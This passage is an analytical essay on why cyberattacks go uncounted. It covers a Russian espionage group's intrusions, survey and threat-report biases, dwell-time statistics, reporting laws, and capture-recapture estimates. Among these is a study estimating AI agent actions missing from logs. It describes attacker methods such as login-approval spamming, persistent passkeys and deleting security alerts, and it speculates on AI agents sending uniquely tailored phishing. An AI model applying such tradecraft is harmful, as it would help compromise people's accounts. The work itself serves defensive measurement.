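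The first break-in happened in late 2025. *Russian spies turn one cloud breach into a stepping stone* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the operators had stolen the password to a "Super Admin" account, which controlled the organisation's email and files. They used a home internet connection near the victim, because a login from far away soon after a real one would have set off an alert. They then sent the account's owner repeated login approval requests until the owner approved one.

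Once inside, the attackers downloaded the organisation's entire cloud drive and its lists of employees. They searched the audit logs, which record what users do, to learn what the defenders could see. They also altered or deleted the security alerts that their entry had triggered.

The operators stayed for several months. They registered their own passkeys, credentials that replace a password, and these kept working after the organisation changed its passwords and signed everyone out. They also found passwords that employees had saved in the cloud drive and used them to get into other accounts, including personal ones that the employer did not monitor. A database might record this as one breach, but each person whose personal account was entered was a separate victim and may have had no way of finding out.

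In 2026 the operators used what they had stolen to target a second organisation. One of them posed as an employee of the first and contacted someone at the second through an encrypted messaging app, where no email filter could check the messages. After the two had talked for a while, the operator sent a link to a page that stole the target's Microsoft login and then led to a document on the subject they had been discussing. Citizen Lab had expected some targets to report attacks because they were puzzled by documents that would not open, but this document opened. *Russian cyber-espionage group used stolen cloud data to hack into organizations* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators then copied large amounts of data from the victim's cloud storage.

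The two break-ins could easily have been recorded as unrelated, because they involved different organisations, one using Google's cloud services and the other Microsoft's login system. According to Markovic, the phishing links connected them. Google made the connection in 2026, after the second break-in. The first attack also made the second harder to detect, since the operator could draw on real names and correspondence. An estimate that assumes every attack has an independent chance of discovery would not account for this.

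### From first attack to publication

The table gives the earliest date that investigators have published for each activity, so the true delays may be longer.

| Activity | First known date | Published | Delay | Investigated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp campaign | Mid-November 2024 | 16 January 2025 | 2 months | Microsoft |
| LOSTKEYS | January 2025, possibly December 2023 | 7 May 2025 | 4 months, possibly 17 | Google |
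| Malware that replaced LOSTKEYS | May 2025 | 20 October 2025 | 5 months | Google; Zscaler published part of it earlier |
| Break-in at the first US organisation | Late 2025 | 17 November 2026 | About a year | Mandiant and Google |
| Large phishing campaigns | January 2026 | 29 September 2026 | Over 8 months | Microsoft |
| iPhone malware emails | 26 March 2026 | Within days | Days | Malfors and Proofpoint |

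The delay before publication is longer than the time an attack goes unnoticed. Mandiant usually starts work when a client asks for help, so someone had probably noticed the first US break-in well before November 2026. Of the 13 large phishing campaigns, the delay applies only to the first, and Microsoft may have published its report within weeks of the last. The iPhone emails became public fastest, perhaps because many people received them at once.

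A more serious problem is that the table can include only published attacks. On the last day of 2025, it would have had three rows and a longest confirmed delay of five months, and it would have left out the break-in that had already happened. Any attacks the group began in the summer of 2026 may be missing now for the same reason. The average known delay is therefore too short, and it can never include attacks that nobody discovers.

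### Did the seizure reduce attacks?

Microsoft wrote in January 2025 that the seizure had a "short-term impact" on the group's phishing and that the group had quickly moved to new domains. This is fairly credible, because Microsoft helped carry out the seizure and had an incentive to describe it as a greater success. By then, Microsoft and the Justice Department had seized or taken down more than 180 websites, compared with 107 domains on the first day. Some of the additional sites may have been new and others may have been online all along, but in either case the first seizure did not stop the group.

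Measuring the seizure's effect would require counting attacks in the same way before and after it. Microsoft reported a rate of about one targeted customer a week before the seizure, but its January report gives no such rate for the weeks after. The quiet in October and early November could mean that the group was rebuilding, or that investigators could no longer see its activity. A seizure removes the domains that investigators already know how to watch, so detected attacks may fall by more than actual attacks.

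The seizure may also have changed how the group attacks. Microsoft thinks the group probably turned to WhatsApp because Microsoft and others had exposed its earlier methods. If so, some attacks moved from email, where Microsoft can examine them, to an app where it can't. A pause of a few weeks is plausible, but there is no good evidence that attacks fell for longer, and Microsoft's account of the group's activity in 2026 makes a lasting reduction unlikely.

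### Do more reports mean more attacks?

Google wrote in October 2025 that the group was using its new malware more aggressively than it had used malware in any earlier campaign. But Google also noted that the group had simplified one part of the malware, which accidentally made it easier to track, and Google may have seen more of it partly for that reason. Google's other evidence was how often the group changed its code, which is a good sign of effort but doesn't show how many people the group attacked.

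Larger campaigns raise a similar problem because they are more likely to be detected. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of recognising a phishing email and reporting it to someone who investigates. Investigators will hear of about 10% of campaigns with 10 recipients (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 95% of campaigns with 300 (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If a group runs 20 campaigns a year and switches from the smaller size to the larger, the number of known campaigns rises from about 2 to 19, and the number of people it attacks rises from 200 to 6,000. The almost tenfold rise in known campaigns would wrongly suggest that the group is running more campaigns, and it would understate the thirtyfold rise in people attacked.

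Microsoft and Google, the two companies that follow the group most closely, also describe its 2026 activity differently. Microsoft saw the group expand to a scale the company had not seen before, while Google, according to Antoniuk, said the group had kept up a steady pace and was still phishing in November. They could both be right if Microsoft saw more of the bulk email and Google saw more of the patient work on individuals. By September the group had already used one organisation's files to get into another, but a reader who had only Microsoft's report at that point might have thought the group was becoming cruder.

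Star Blizzard probably emailed more people in 2026 than in 2024, because the large campaigns were a change in method as well as in number. There is no basis for saying how many more. These emails were only attempts, and nobody has published figures showing whether the group got into more accounts.

### Mailing software and AI agents

None of this activity clearly required AI. A mass-mailing platform takes a list of addresses and a template, fills in the names and sends the emails. It does not choose the targets or decide what to do when one of them answers. Microsoft had already seen the group use commercial email-marketing services in 2023.

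An AI agent could choose the targets and answer their replies. The 2026 campaigns still required someone to answer, because Star Blizzard sent the archive containing the malware to people who had replied. But if 300 emails brought 15 replies, one operator could answer them all in a day without an agent. The conversation with the employee of the second US organisation took more skill, though Star Blizzard's operators had been deceiving people through long correspondence for years before language models could.

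Neither of Shields's analyses describes Star Blizzard using AI, nor do Microsoft's WhatsApp report or the articles by Starks and Antoniuk. Investigators do sometimes raise the possibility. For example, Scroxton (2026), in *Russian APT Laundry Bear perfects zero-click phishing attack*, covers a different Russian state group whose technique was "likely developed with the help of an AI". But the absence of AI from the Star Blizzard reports is weak evidence that the group didn't use it, because investigators worked mainly from malware, links and sender accounts, not from provider logs.

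## What surveys and threat reports count, and whom they miss

Investigators have followed few hacking groups as closely as Star Blizzard. Figures for cyberattacks in general come mainly from surveys of possible victims, security companies' reports and records of attacks reported to the police. Each source misses different attacks, and some of the best-known figures do not measure what people cite them for.

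### What British businesses notice

The UK government's annual survey is one of the better sources because it starts from a random sample, whereas most counts start from victims who came forward. The research company Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities by telephone or online between August and December 2025, and weighted the businesses' answers to match the country's mix of sizes, sectors and regions. In the survey, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous twelve months, which corresponds to an estimated 612,000 nationwide. Among charities the share was 28%, or about 57,000. The figure for businesses was also 43% a year earlier, and 50% the year before that.

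With about 2,100 answers, chance could move a figure of 43% by roughly two percentage points either way, or slightly more because of the weighting. A more serious limit is that the survey covers only attacks that organisations were "able to identify and willing to report". Firms cannot report break-ins they have not noticed, so surveying more firms would not solve this problem.

This limit probably makes the survey better at recording failed phishing than successful phishing. A firm can report a phishing email that an employee recognises, but it may not know about one that persuaded an employee to type in a password. Security improvements can also change the figure in misleading ways, since better monitoring can raise it and a better email filter can lower it by keeping phishing out of employees' sight. The fall from 50% to 43% could therefore mean that attackers sent less phishing or that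 fewer people noticed it.

The difference between large and small firms is just as hard to interpret. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, 69% reported a breach or attack, compared with 42% of those with fewer than ten. Large firms have more staff to receive phishing emails and more money to steal, but they also have more people looking for attacks. If attackers targeted 80% of the firms in both groups, and 86% of the targeted large firms and 53% of the targeted small ones noticed, the survey results would still be 69% and 42%. Equal rates of attack are unlikely, but the published figures do not rule them out.

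The survey also leaves out many of the people Star Blizzard attacks. It excludes sole traders and public bodies other than schools, colleges and universities, and it does not cover private individuals, such as a retired diplomat with a personal email account. Even among businesses, attacks by states are probably too rare for a survey of this size to measure. The government's figures imply that about 1.4 million businesses fall within the survey's scope. If a foreign intelligence service attacked 1,000 of them in a year, a random sample of 2,112 would include one or two on average, and they might not have noticed the attack.

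### How one answer becomes ten billion dollars

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, argue that surveys of financial losses, on the other hand, tend to exaggerate, because a few victims suffer most of the losses and so a few answers determine the total. They cite complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in which the average loss was $5,580 but the median (the loss of the victim in the middle) was only $575. If losses follow a Pareto distribution, a standard model for very unequal quantities such as wealth, that gap means that 1% of the victims suffered 78% of the losses. A random sample will include many people who lost a little and perhaps one who lost a great deal.

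Mistakes in the answers don't cancel out either, because a respondent cannot report a loss below zero but can overstate one without limit. Suppose a survey questions 1,000 people in a country of 200 million, so that every dollar they report adds $200,000 to the national estimate. Twenty of them were victims; nineteen lost $200 each, and one lost $5,000.

| What the largest victim reports | Total in the sample | National estimate |
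|---|---|---|
| $5,000, the true loss | $8,800 | $1.76 billion |
| $50,000, because of an extra zero | $53,800 | $10.76 billion |
| Nothing | $3,800 | $0.76 billion |

One extra zero raises the estimate by $9 billion. The same person could lower it by at most $1 billion.

Something similar happened in a 2006 survey of identity theft by the US Federal Trade Commission, which reached about 5,000 people. Its analysts discarded two answers, one because the loss was not identity theft and the other because it did not fit the rest of the record. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate of $15.6 billion, for a total of $52.9 billion. That is close to the commission's estimates for 2004 and 2008, which Florêncio and Herley give as $47 billion and $54 billion. The drop and recovery in the published estimates may therefore not reflect a real change in identity theft.

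Even when everyone answers honestly, a survey's estimate of total losses can depend on very few people. Titus, Heinzelmann and Boyle (1995), in *Victimization of Persons by Fraud*, surveyed 1,246 American adults in 1991 and estimated that fraud cost the country $40 billion a year. The four largest losses in their sample, between $17,000 and $65,000, account for about 60% of that estimate, and the largest adds nearly $10 billion. Titus and colleagues believed that their sample did not contain too many people with very high losses. They may have been right, but a second sample of the same size could easily have contained one or eight such people instead of four.

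Surveys of rare crimes have two further problems. If 1% of people have suffered a crime and another 1% invent answers, up to half of the reported cases may be false. And if victims are five times as likely as other people to take part in a survey about the crime, the survey will find a rate about five times too high. Florêncio and Herley suspect this happened in a 2007 phishing survey by the research company Gartner, which found ten times as many victims as studies that did not rely on surveys.

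Their criticism hardly affects the British figure of 43%, since every firm counts about equally and one mistaken answer changes the result by about a twentieth of a percentage point. It affects totals much more, such as the UK government's estimate that businesses suffered 5.19 million cyber crimes in the year. Among businesses that suffered any, the median was three and the mean was 19, so a minority with very many crimes accounts for most of the total. Roughly 400 of the businesses questioned had suffered a cyber crime. If one of them had mistakenly reported 2,000 too many, the mean would have risen by five and the national estimate by about 1.3 million, ignoring survey weights.

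Florêncio and Herley recommend discarding any estimate that comes without a median or a similar measure, and the government publishes the median beside the mean. In the latest edition of its survey, it also let respondents enter higher numbers than before and added some checks on their answers. For costs, it relies on medians and percentiles, and the median cost of a business's most disruptive breach or attack was £0. It acknowledges that a survey of this size cannot measure rare, very expensive incidents well.

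Surveys can therefore miss many unnoticed attacks and still overstate the cost of cybercrime, so missed attacks are not a good reason to adjust every published figure upwards.

### Why companies publish some attacks and not others

Security companies see attacks that the victims never noticed and surveys therefore miss, but the companies choose what to publish in their threat reports. For *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018. Companies that sell security services wrote 629 of them, and independent research centres such as Citizen Lab wrote the other 71.

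Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports, or 13%, discussed an attack on civil society, meaning groups such as NGOs, activists and journalists. Such attacks were the main subject of 22 reports, about 4% of the total, while 30 gave them limited attention and 30 mentioned them in passing. Only eight company reports tracked the use of commercial spyware, which governments buy to break into phones, against particular targets, although Citizen Lab had found spyware servers linked to 51 countries by 2018.

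Maschmeyer and colleagues explain this pattern by how the companies earn money. The companies publish some reports for free and sell others to subscribers, along with protection services. A free report on an ingenious attack against a ministry or a large bank shows potential clients how skilled the company's researchers are. A researcher who then worked at the security company Kaspersky said the purpose was a "PR-coup" to attract customers and gain respect in the industry. The companies therefore have reason to prefer new techniques, important victims and notorious attackers. An NGO that loses its passwords to an ordinary fake login page gives them little to advertise and usually can't afford their services.

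Nobody knows the true share, so the 13% does not prove that companies under-report these attacks. Reports on APT28, a hacking group that US prosecutors have linked to Russian military intelligence, provide better evidence. The security company SecureWorks found that 36% of the targets in one of the group's 2016 phishing campaigns belonged to civil society. The share was 21% in an operation that Citizen Lab studied in 2017, which was probably also the work of APT28. If civil society made up that much of the group's targets, most broad accounts of the group should mention it. Yet only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on APT28 did, and only two made it a priority. Just nine mentioned the theft of passwords through phishing, which is also Star Blizzard's usual method. Some of the reports that did not mention civil society may have covered a single break-in at a government office, so the comparison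 is only suggestive.

The companies' silence is easier to examine in two other cases. Someone spent about $1,000 phishing Tibetan activists between early 2016 and July 2017, and no company wrote about it before Citizen Lab did. Six months later, Recorded Future described the same attacker, who was by then using more sophisticated methods. In 2018 another company, Trend Micro, reported on a different group, which Citizen Lab had also seen attack Tibetans. Trend Micro named government, health care, transport and technology as the group's targets. Its analysts included the domain tibetnews.today in their list of technical evidence but did not discuss what it implied about the targets.

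The study has weaknesses. Deibert directs Citizen Lab, whose reports form part of the comparison, and the three researchers acknowledge that independent centres have their own bias towards civil society. They interviewed only one researcher at a security company, and they do not claim to have proved that profit causes the pattern. Companies may see fewer of these attacks, as Citizen Lab suggested. Either way, the attacks are missing from published reports and from any count based on them.

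This bias probably affects coverage of Russian groups less than coverage of most attackers. Where companies attributed attacks on civil society to a government, they named China, Russia or Iran in 88% of cases. Independent centres attributed more attacks to other governments, including those of Mexico and Ethiopia, than to these three combined. Star Blizzard is notorious enough to interest companies even when its victims are small NGOs, so companies may publish much less about a less famous group that uses equally simple methods. A preference for novelty may have influenced what companies published even about Star Blizzard. Google's two detailed reports in 2025 covered the group's malware rather than its usual password theft.

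Gaps in threat reports can also distort estimates of how much AI adds to the risk. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. For each, they first estimated the risk without AI, using threat intelligence, past cases and expert review, and then how much AI would raise it. If AI doubled the number of attacks of some kind, and only 100 of 1,000 earlier attacks were known, an estimate based on the known attacks would predict 100 more when there would actually be 1,000 more. Expert review may correct part of such an error, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

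### How long intruders stay

Companies that investigate break-ins also publish figures on dwell time. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median dwell time in the cases it investigated during 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Koreans had obtained remote IT jobs.

In 52% of the cases, the organisation found the first evidence itself. Someone else warned it in another 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in the remaining 14%. The attackers' share was higher for ransomware, at 44%, because the gang has to contact the victim to demand money. Among the cases that attackers did not reveal, an outsider was the first to notice about 40%, even though these organisations could afford to hire Mandiant.

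Like the publication delays for Star Blizzard, these figures leave out every attack that nobody has discovered. In a hypothetical set of ten break-ins, defenders discover seven, after 3, 5, 8, 11, 14, 20 and 40 days, and never discover the other three. The median for the seven known cases is 11 days. If the three undiscovered intruders each stay for more than 40 days, the median for all ten is 17 days, but nobody has the information to calculate it.

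Better detection can make the published median look worse. If investigators in this example find one of the three missing intruders after 400 days, the median for known cases rises from 11 days to 12.5, even though defenders know more than before. Mandiant attributes the actual rise from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and North Korean IT workers. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attacker groups it saw in 2025, twice their share in 2024. That could be because spying increased, because more of it was discovered, or because Mandiant's mix of clients changed.

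The share of victims warned by an outsider is similarly hard to interpret. It fell from 43% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, while the share that found the evidence themselves rose from 43% to 52%. Organisations may have become better at finding intruders. But the shares would have shifted the same way if no organisation had improved and outsiders had warned fewer victims, leaving more intruders undiscovered.

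Organisations can also lose evidence when an intruder goes undetected for a long time. Intruders who used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM remained for 393 days on average, while organisations commonly keep their logs for 90 days. By the time an organisation discovers the intruder, it may have deleted the records of how they got in. The case still counts as an identified attack, but it may provide no information about the attacker's methods, including any use of AI to get in.

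Mandiant saw attackers use language models for research, deceptive messages and malware in 2025, but it did not consider AI the direct cause of that year's breaches. It blamed the vast majority of successful intrusions on ordinary human and organisational failures. Its investigators are well placed to judge the intrusions they examined, but they could not assess those that nobody discovered, and small NGOs are unlikely to be well represented among their clients.

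### Where the 15% figure comes from

The US Department of Justice estimates that 15% of "the nation's fraud victims" report their crimes to law enforcement. The estimate appears in *Financial Fraud Crime Victims*, a page of advice for victims, which names no study as its source. The page covers fraud ranging from telephone sales to embezzlement, and internet fraud is one of twelve examples. Writers on cybersecurity often state that victims report only about 15% of cybercrime to the police. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, for example, attributes this finding to the department, although the department's estimate is for fraud in general.

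The FBI later repeated the 15% figure in its report on internet crime in 2016, which may be how a claim about fraud turned into one about cybercrime. Krebs on Security's *FBI Extortion CEO Fraud Among Top Online Fraud Complaints in 2016* (2017) used it to estimate that online fraud had cost Americans about $9 billion that year, compared with the $1.33 billion in complaints. Dividing by 15% is valid only if people who didn't report lost as much, on average, as those who did. That is doubtful, since the US Department of Justice lists small losses among the reasons for not reporting. Even if the 15% is right, the true cost was probably below $9 billion.

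Surveys of fraud victims support a figure of about this size. The Office of Justice Programs' *Financial Fraud United States 2017* found that about 14% of victims of personal financial fraud had reported it to the police. *Black's Theory and Fraud Victims* (2001) cites a national survey on white-collar crime in which 21% of victims had reported it, including reports to consumer protection agencies. Nearly 95% of people in that survey had said they would report such a crime, so asking people whether they would report a crime is a poor way to estimate how many do.

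For cybercrime, *Full Count?* (2020) cites the FBI's own admission that its complaint database captures only about 12% of cases. That is close to the 15% figure but no easier to verify, because calculating it requires the total number of cybercrimes, which nobody knows.

Neither percentage can be used to estimate espionage. People who lose money to fraud usually find out eventually, but someone whose email a spy has copied may never find out. Surveys of fraud victims also include only people who know they are victims, so 15% is an estimate of the share of *noticed* crimes that reach the police. If victims noticed one attack in five and reported 15% of those, the police would hear of 3% of all attacks. Dividing the police figure by 15% would then give only a fifth of the true number.

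### What reporting laws can change

Governments have tried to raise the share of incidents that victims report by making reporting compulsory. In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health care to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. These duties apply only once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a draft in April 2024 and in 2025 postponed the final version to 2026.

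The European Union's NIS2 directive has been in force since January 2023. Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law, and many missed that deadline. Organisations in the sectors the directive covers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

Under both laws, the time limit for reporting begins when the victim learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. The laws can therefore make reluctant victims report, but they have no direct effect on victims who have noticed nothing. In the invented example from the first section, attackers carried out 1,000 attacks, and victims noticed 400 and reported 200. A perfectly enforced law would double the number of reports to 400, but the other 600 attacks would remain unknown.

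Compulsory reporting could still help defenders find some of those 600. An agency that receives reports from many organisations can compare them and warn others what to search for. Google and Mandiant connected Star Blizzard's break-ins at two American organisations by their phishing links, and an agency with detailed reports from both might have done the same. A common format would make duplicates easier to remove. Clear duties might also help firms that don't know what to do. In the UK government's survey, only 34% of businesses had written guidance on whom to notify after an incident, and 32% had guidance on when to report one externally.

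Many of Star Blizzard's targets would gain little directly from NIS2 or CIRCIA. Neither law requires a retired general to report a break-in to a private email account, and most small NGOs and newsrooms fall outside the sectors covered. A failed phishing email will rarely be serious enough to report. An organisation that does not look for intruders will also have few incidents to report, so it may appear safer than one that looks hard. NIS2 partly addresses this by requiring the organisations it covers to manage their security risks and prepare for incidents. CIRCIA requires organisations to report incidents and preserve evidence, which does little to make them look for intruders.

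## Estimating unseen attacks from overlapping lists

Surveys and threat reports all miss some attacks, but comparing two incomplete lists can sometimes show roughly how many attacks are missing from both. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from the study of wildlife. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back, then later catches a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch are marked, the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

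### How two lists give a total

For cyberattacks, two lists of identified attacks take the place of the two catches. Suppose company A has identified 60 attacks, company B has identified 40, and 12 attacks are on both lists. A has found 12 of B's 40 attacks, or 30%. If A was no more likely to find B's attacks than any others, it has found about 30% of all attacks, so its 60 imply a total of 200. In general, if the lists have a and b entries and share m of them, the estimated total is

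N = ab/m = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The two companies have seen 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different attacks, which leaves 112 that neither has seen.

A small overlap makes the estimate uncertain. If the true total is 200, chance alone could put the overlap anywhere between about 7 and 17, and the estimate anywhere between 343 and 141. The formula also tends to give too high a total when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when the lists share nothing. The statistician Douglas Chapman published a correction in 1951:

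N = (a + 1)(b + 1)/(m + 1) − 1 = 61 × 41 / 13 − 1 ≈ 191

*Onions in the Crosshairs* (2017), a study of surveillance on the Tor anonymity network, uses Chapman's version to avoid dividing by zero. The correction helps with small numbers but does not fix lists that are unsuitable for the method.

### Phishing lists in 2007

Weaver and Collins (2007), in *Fishing for phishes*, applied capture-recapture to two major lists of phishing sites over 80 days. Phishers varied their web addresses to get past filters, so one scam could appear under many addresses, and each list might favour certain kinds of phishing. Weaver and Collins therefore grouped sites that behaved alike in several respects and counted each group as one scam. They also counted netblocks (blocks of 256 neighbouring internet addresses).

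They estimated that the lists captured about 40% of the scams and 80% of the netblocks. The netblock figure is probably higher because one netblock can host many scams, and investigators need to notice only one of them to list the netblock. Using the 80% figure would underestimate how many attacks go unseen.

Banks hire take-down companies to find websites that imitate them and get these sites removed. The companies bought reports of phishing sites from many places and ran their own detectors. *Co-operating to tackle “phishing”* (Clayton and Moore, 2008) attributes the large differences between lists of phishing sites to the companies not sharing their results with competitors. A company could therefore know about a site that imitated a competitor's client while the competitor, which had the contract to remove it, did not.

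*An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Attack and Defense* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) uses lists from two take-down companies, a brand owner, an industry group and PhishTank, a public list run by volunteers. In the last three months of 2007, Moore and Clayton counted 7,106 phishing sites that imitated clients of one take-down company, which they called A. Of these sites, 2,267 appeared only on A's list, 2,219 appeared only on the other lists, and 2,620 appeared on both. The other sources had found 2,225 of the shared sites before A did. A had also missed 1,215 of the 2,368 sites counted for one of its client banks.

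Clayton's summary, *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, reports that phishing sites stayed online about five days longer when the company responsible for removing them did not know they existed. It estimates that the lack of data sharing between these companies put $326 million a year at risk.

The capture-recapture formula gives a total of about 9,030 sites imitating A's clients (4,887 × 4,839 / 2,620), so about 1,920 were on none of the lists. Both estimates are probably too low, because the lists shared some sources.

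Another comparison by Moore and Clayton suggests how large such an error can be. They found 2,585 ordinary phishing sites listed only by PhishTank, 3,019 listed only by one company, and 5,711 listed by both. The formula gives a total of about 12,700, of which PhishTank had found 65%. But after examining more lists, they concluded that PhishTank identified 34.9% of phishing sites. Some of the gap may exist because the two percentages cover different months and kinds of site, but PhishTank and the company may also have found many of the same sites while both missed others.

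### What makes the estimate too high or too low

The table shows what happens to the invented example when something goes wrong. The true total is 200 in every row but the last.

| Problem | List A | List B | Overlap | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 12 | 200 |
| A tells B about 20 attacks that B had missed | 60 | 60 | 32 | 113 |
| Half the attacks are easy to find (50% chance for each company) and half are hard (5%) | 55 | 55 | 25 | 121 |
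| The companies mostly watch different industries | 60 | 40 | 4 | 600 |
| Analysts fail to recognise half the shared attacks as the same | 60 | 40 | 6 | 400 |
| Analysts wrongly match six pairs of different attacks | 60 | 40 | 18 | 133 |
| Another 100 attacks have no chance of being on either list, so the true total is 300 | 60 | 40 | 12 | 200 |

Sharing is the most awkward problem, because it is otherwise good practice. After A tells B about 20 attacks, the two companies still know of the same 88 attacks between them, but the estimated number of unseen attacks falls from 112 to about 25. If A gave B its whole list, the estimated total would be 88, leaving no unseen attacks.

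Lists can overlap too much even if nobody shares their findings, because some attacks are easier for everyone to find. Researchers who estimated the size of the early web from the overlap between search engines recognised that, for a similar reason, their figure was only a lower bound. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) reports that the statisticians Dobra and Fienberg allowed for such differences when they reanalysed the data in 2004 and got about 2.5 times the original figure.

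An analyst could try to avoid this by estimating easy and hard attacks separately. In the example, though, each company would have found only about five of the hard attacks, and their lists would usually have none of these in common. Quiet espionage poses the same difficulty, because the lists contain the fewest entries for the attacks that most need estimating.

The unit being counted also matters. If one campaign uses 100 domains and two companies each find ten, with one in common, the formula correctly estimates 100 domains. Reporting this as 100 attacks would count one campaign 100 times.

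### Checking estimates against other evidence

The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest to spot, since an attack that can't appear on any list has no effect on the calculation. Research on denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic, shows how misleading the resulting estimate can be. In one common type, the attacker sends requests to servers around the internet with the victim's address forged as the sender, so the servers reply to the victim. For *1000 days of UDP amplification DDoS attacks*, Thomas, Clayton and Beresford (2017) set up honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract attackers and record their activity, to pose as servers suitable for these attacks. The honeypots, typically about 65 at a time, recorded 5.18 million attacks. Using capture-recapture, the researchers estimated that the honeypots could detect between 85.1% and 96.6% of all such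 attacks.

*SoK* (2023), a review of honeypot research, compared later data from the same honeypots with the records of a company that protects networks from these attacks. The honeypots had detected 11% of the company's cases involving one commonly misused type of server and 4% of those involving another. Nawrocki, Jonker and colleagues (2021), in *The Far Side of DNS Amplification*, similarly found that a large honeypot network missed 96% of the attacks they detected at internet exchanges.

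Honeypots that saw nearly all attacks should have seen most of the company's cases, even though attackers may have changed their methods after 2017 and the company's records covered only some networks. *SoK*'s explanation is that some attackers probably work from lists of servers that include no honeypots. The honeypots' records can then overlap heavily, and adding more honeypots turns up few new attacks, no matter how many attacks miss them all.

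Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested whether capture-recapture could estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from all its logs, using cases where the true number was known. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions and repeatedly shut down the software that delivered two activity logs, which made both logs lose records. A third source recorded what the actions had changed by the end of the session. It did not depend on the delivery software, but it missed actions that the agent had later undone.

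Theodoro excluded 23 runs for technical faults, many of which occurred around when the laptop went to sleep or ran low on battery. In the remaining 277 runs, the method's 95% interval contained the true number of actions 269 times with all three sources, but only 10 times with the two activity logs alone. With the two logs, the estimate was on average 54 actions too low in runs of 316 to 353 actions. Both logs had lost records in the same outages, so comparing them revealed little about the actions missing from both.

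In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs a fifth more likely to lose actions that the third source could not record either. The share of intervals containing the true number fell from about 95% to 19%. The intervals barely widened, so an analyst who saw only the results would have had no warning. Theodoro concludes that the only way to judge such an estimate is to examine how the lists were made.

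These experiments used one test system and concerned an agent's actions rather than cyberattacks, but two security companies' lists of attacks can resemble the two activity logs. If both companies rely on the same email filters or search for the same published signs, they will tend to miss the same attacks. A list from a different kind of source, such as the records on a server the attackers used, would help more. The FBI had such a source when it got inside the ransomware gang Hive's systems.

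### Why the seized domains give no total

The Justice Department seized 41 of Star Blizzard's domains in October 2024 and Microsoft seized 66, with no domains in common. An estimate of how many domains both missed would in principle depend on that overlap, and with an overlap of zero, the basic formula would divide by zero. Chapman's version avoids this and gives a total of 42 × 67 / 1 − 1 = 2,813 domains.

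That number is meaningless because the Justice Department and Microsoft were cooperating, and only one of them needed to seize each domain. The lack of overlap reflects how they divided the work, not how many domains they missed. If both had listed all 107 domains, the formula would have given a total of 107. The same knowledge of the group could therefore produce an estimate of zero missing domains or more than 2,700, depending on who filed for which domain.

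Other lists of the group's activity have the opposite problem. Citizen Lab and Proofpoint compared evidence, and any investigator could find the same domains with the method Recorded Future had published. Lists made this way would overlap too much, making the estimate too low. Outsiders cannot make a similar estimate for targets, because Microsoft has not published the names of the 82 customers it counted.

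### Lists that could work

Email providers are in the best position to produce suitable lists. Each would search its own records for people Star Blizzard had targeted, without tips from the others, and the providers would then count how many people they had in common. They would need to match people rather than accounts, because an attack on a Gmail account can appear in Google's records but usually not in Microsoft's. With lists of accounts, the overlap would be close to zero and the estimate far too high. Matching people would still help only with those whom the group had attacked through several providers.

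A better option may be to compare what the sender's and recipient's email providers each detect. When one of the group's operators writes from a Proton account to a Gmail address, Proton may notice that the account is suspicious, and Google may notice the message. Each company could list the Gmail addresses involved, and the overlap between the lists would give an estimate of how many Gmail users the group had written to from Proton. The estimate would leave out the emails that the group has sent since March 2026 from accounts on hacked websites, and its approaches through messaging apps. Proton and Google might also both find the clumsiest attacks most easily, which would make the estimate too low.

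The providers would not have to reveal their users to each other. With private set intersection, a cryptographic technique, two parties can learn how many entries their lists share without disclosing the entries. The formula needs only that number and the lengths of the two lists.

Keeping the lists independent would be harder, since providers should warn each other about attacks quickly. They could share warnings and still separate out their own findings if they recorded how and when they found each target. In *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?*, Moore proposed a similar system for take-down companies, in which a trusted third party would pool their lists and label each entry with its source and time. The system was meant to remove phishing sites faster, but a statistician could also use these labels to leave out entries that a company had learned from someone else. Moore also saw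 that companies might claim to have found copied entries themselves, and suggested planting fake entries to catch them.

Eric Olson of Cyveillance, a take-down company, argued that forced sharing would remove the reward for investing in better detection. An employee of PhishLabs, another take-down company, pointed out that many companies' contracts forbade them to pass on the addresses. Private matching might partly answer both objections, because it would not give competitors any entries they could use.

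### Unique messages and short-lived domains

These estimates depend on recognising when two entries describe the same attack, which was difficult long before AI agents. In 2007 the "rock-phish" gang put a different web address in each email. Moore and Clayton found that 120,662 reports to PhishTank involved only 3,260 domains, all used by that gang.

Analysts have since developed rules for combining such reports. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Terminology* describes a rule that counts reports as one attack if they share a hostname and a target and were made within seven days of each other. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2022* identified about 1.1 million attacks from more than three million reports after removing duplicates.

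A rule like this fails if every target gets a different domain, and Star Blizzard was already close to doing this in 2024. An AI agent could go further at little extra cost, writing each target a different email under a different name and registering a new domain for each. Two companies that had each caught part of the same campaign might then find nothing in common between the attacks they saw. If the analysts in the invented example recognised only three of the 12 shared attacks, their estimate would rise from 200 to 800 even though the number of attacks had not changed.

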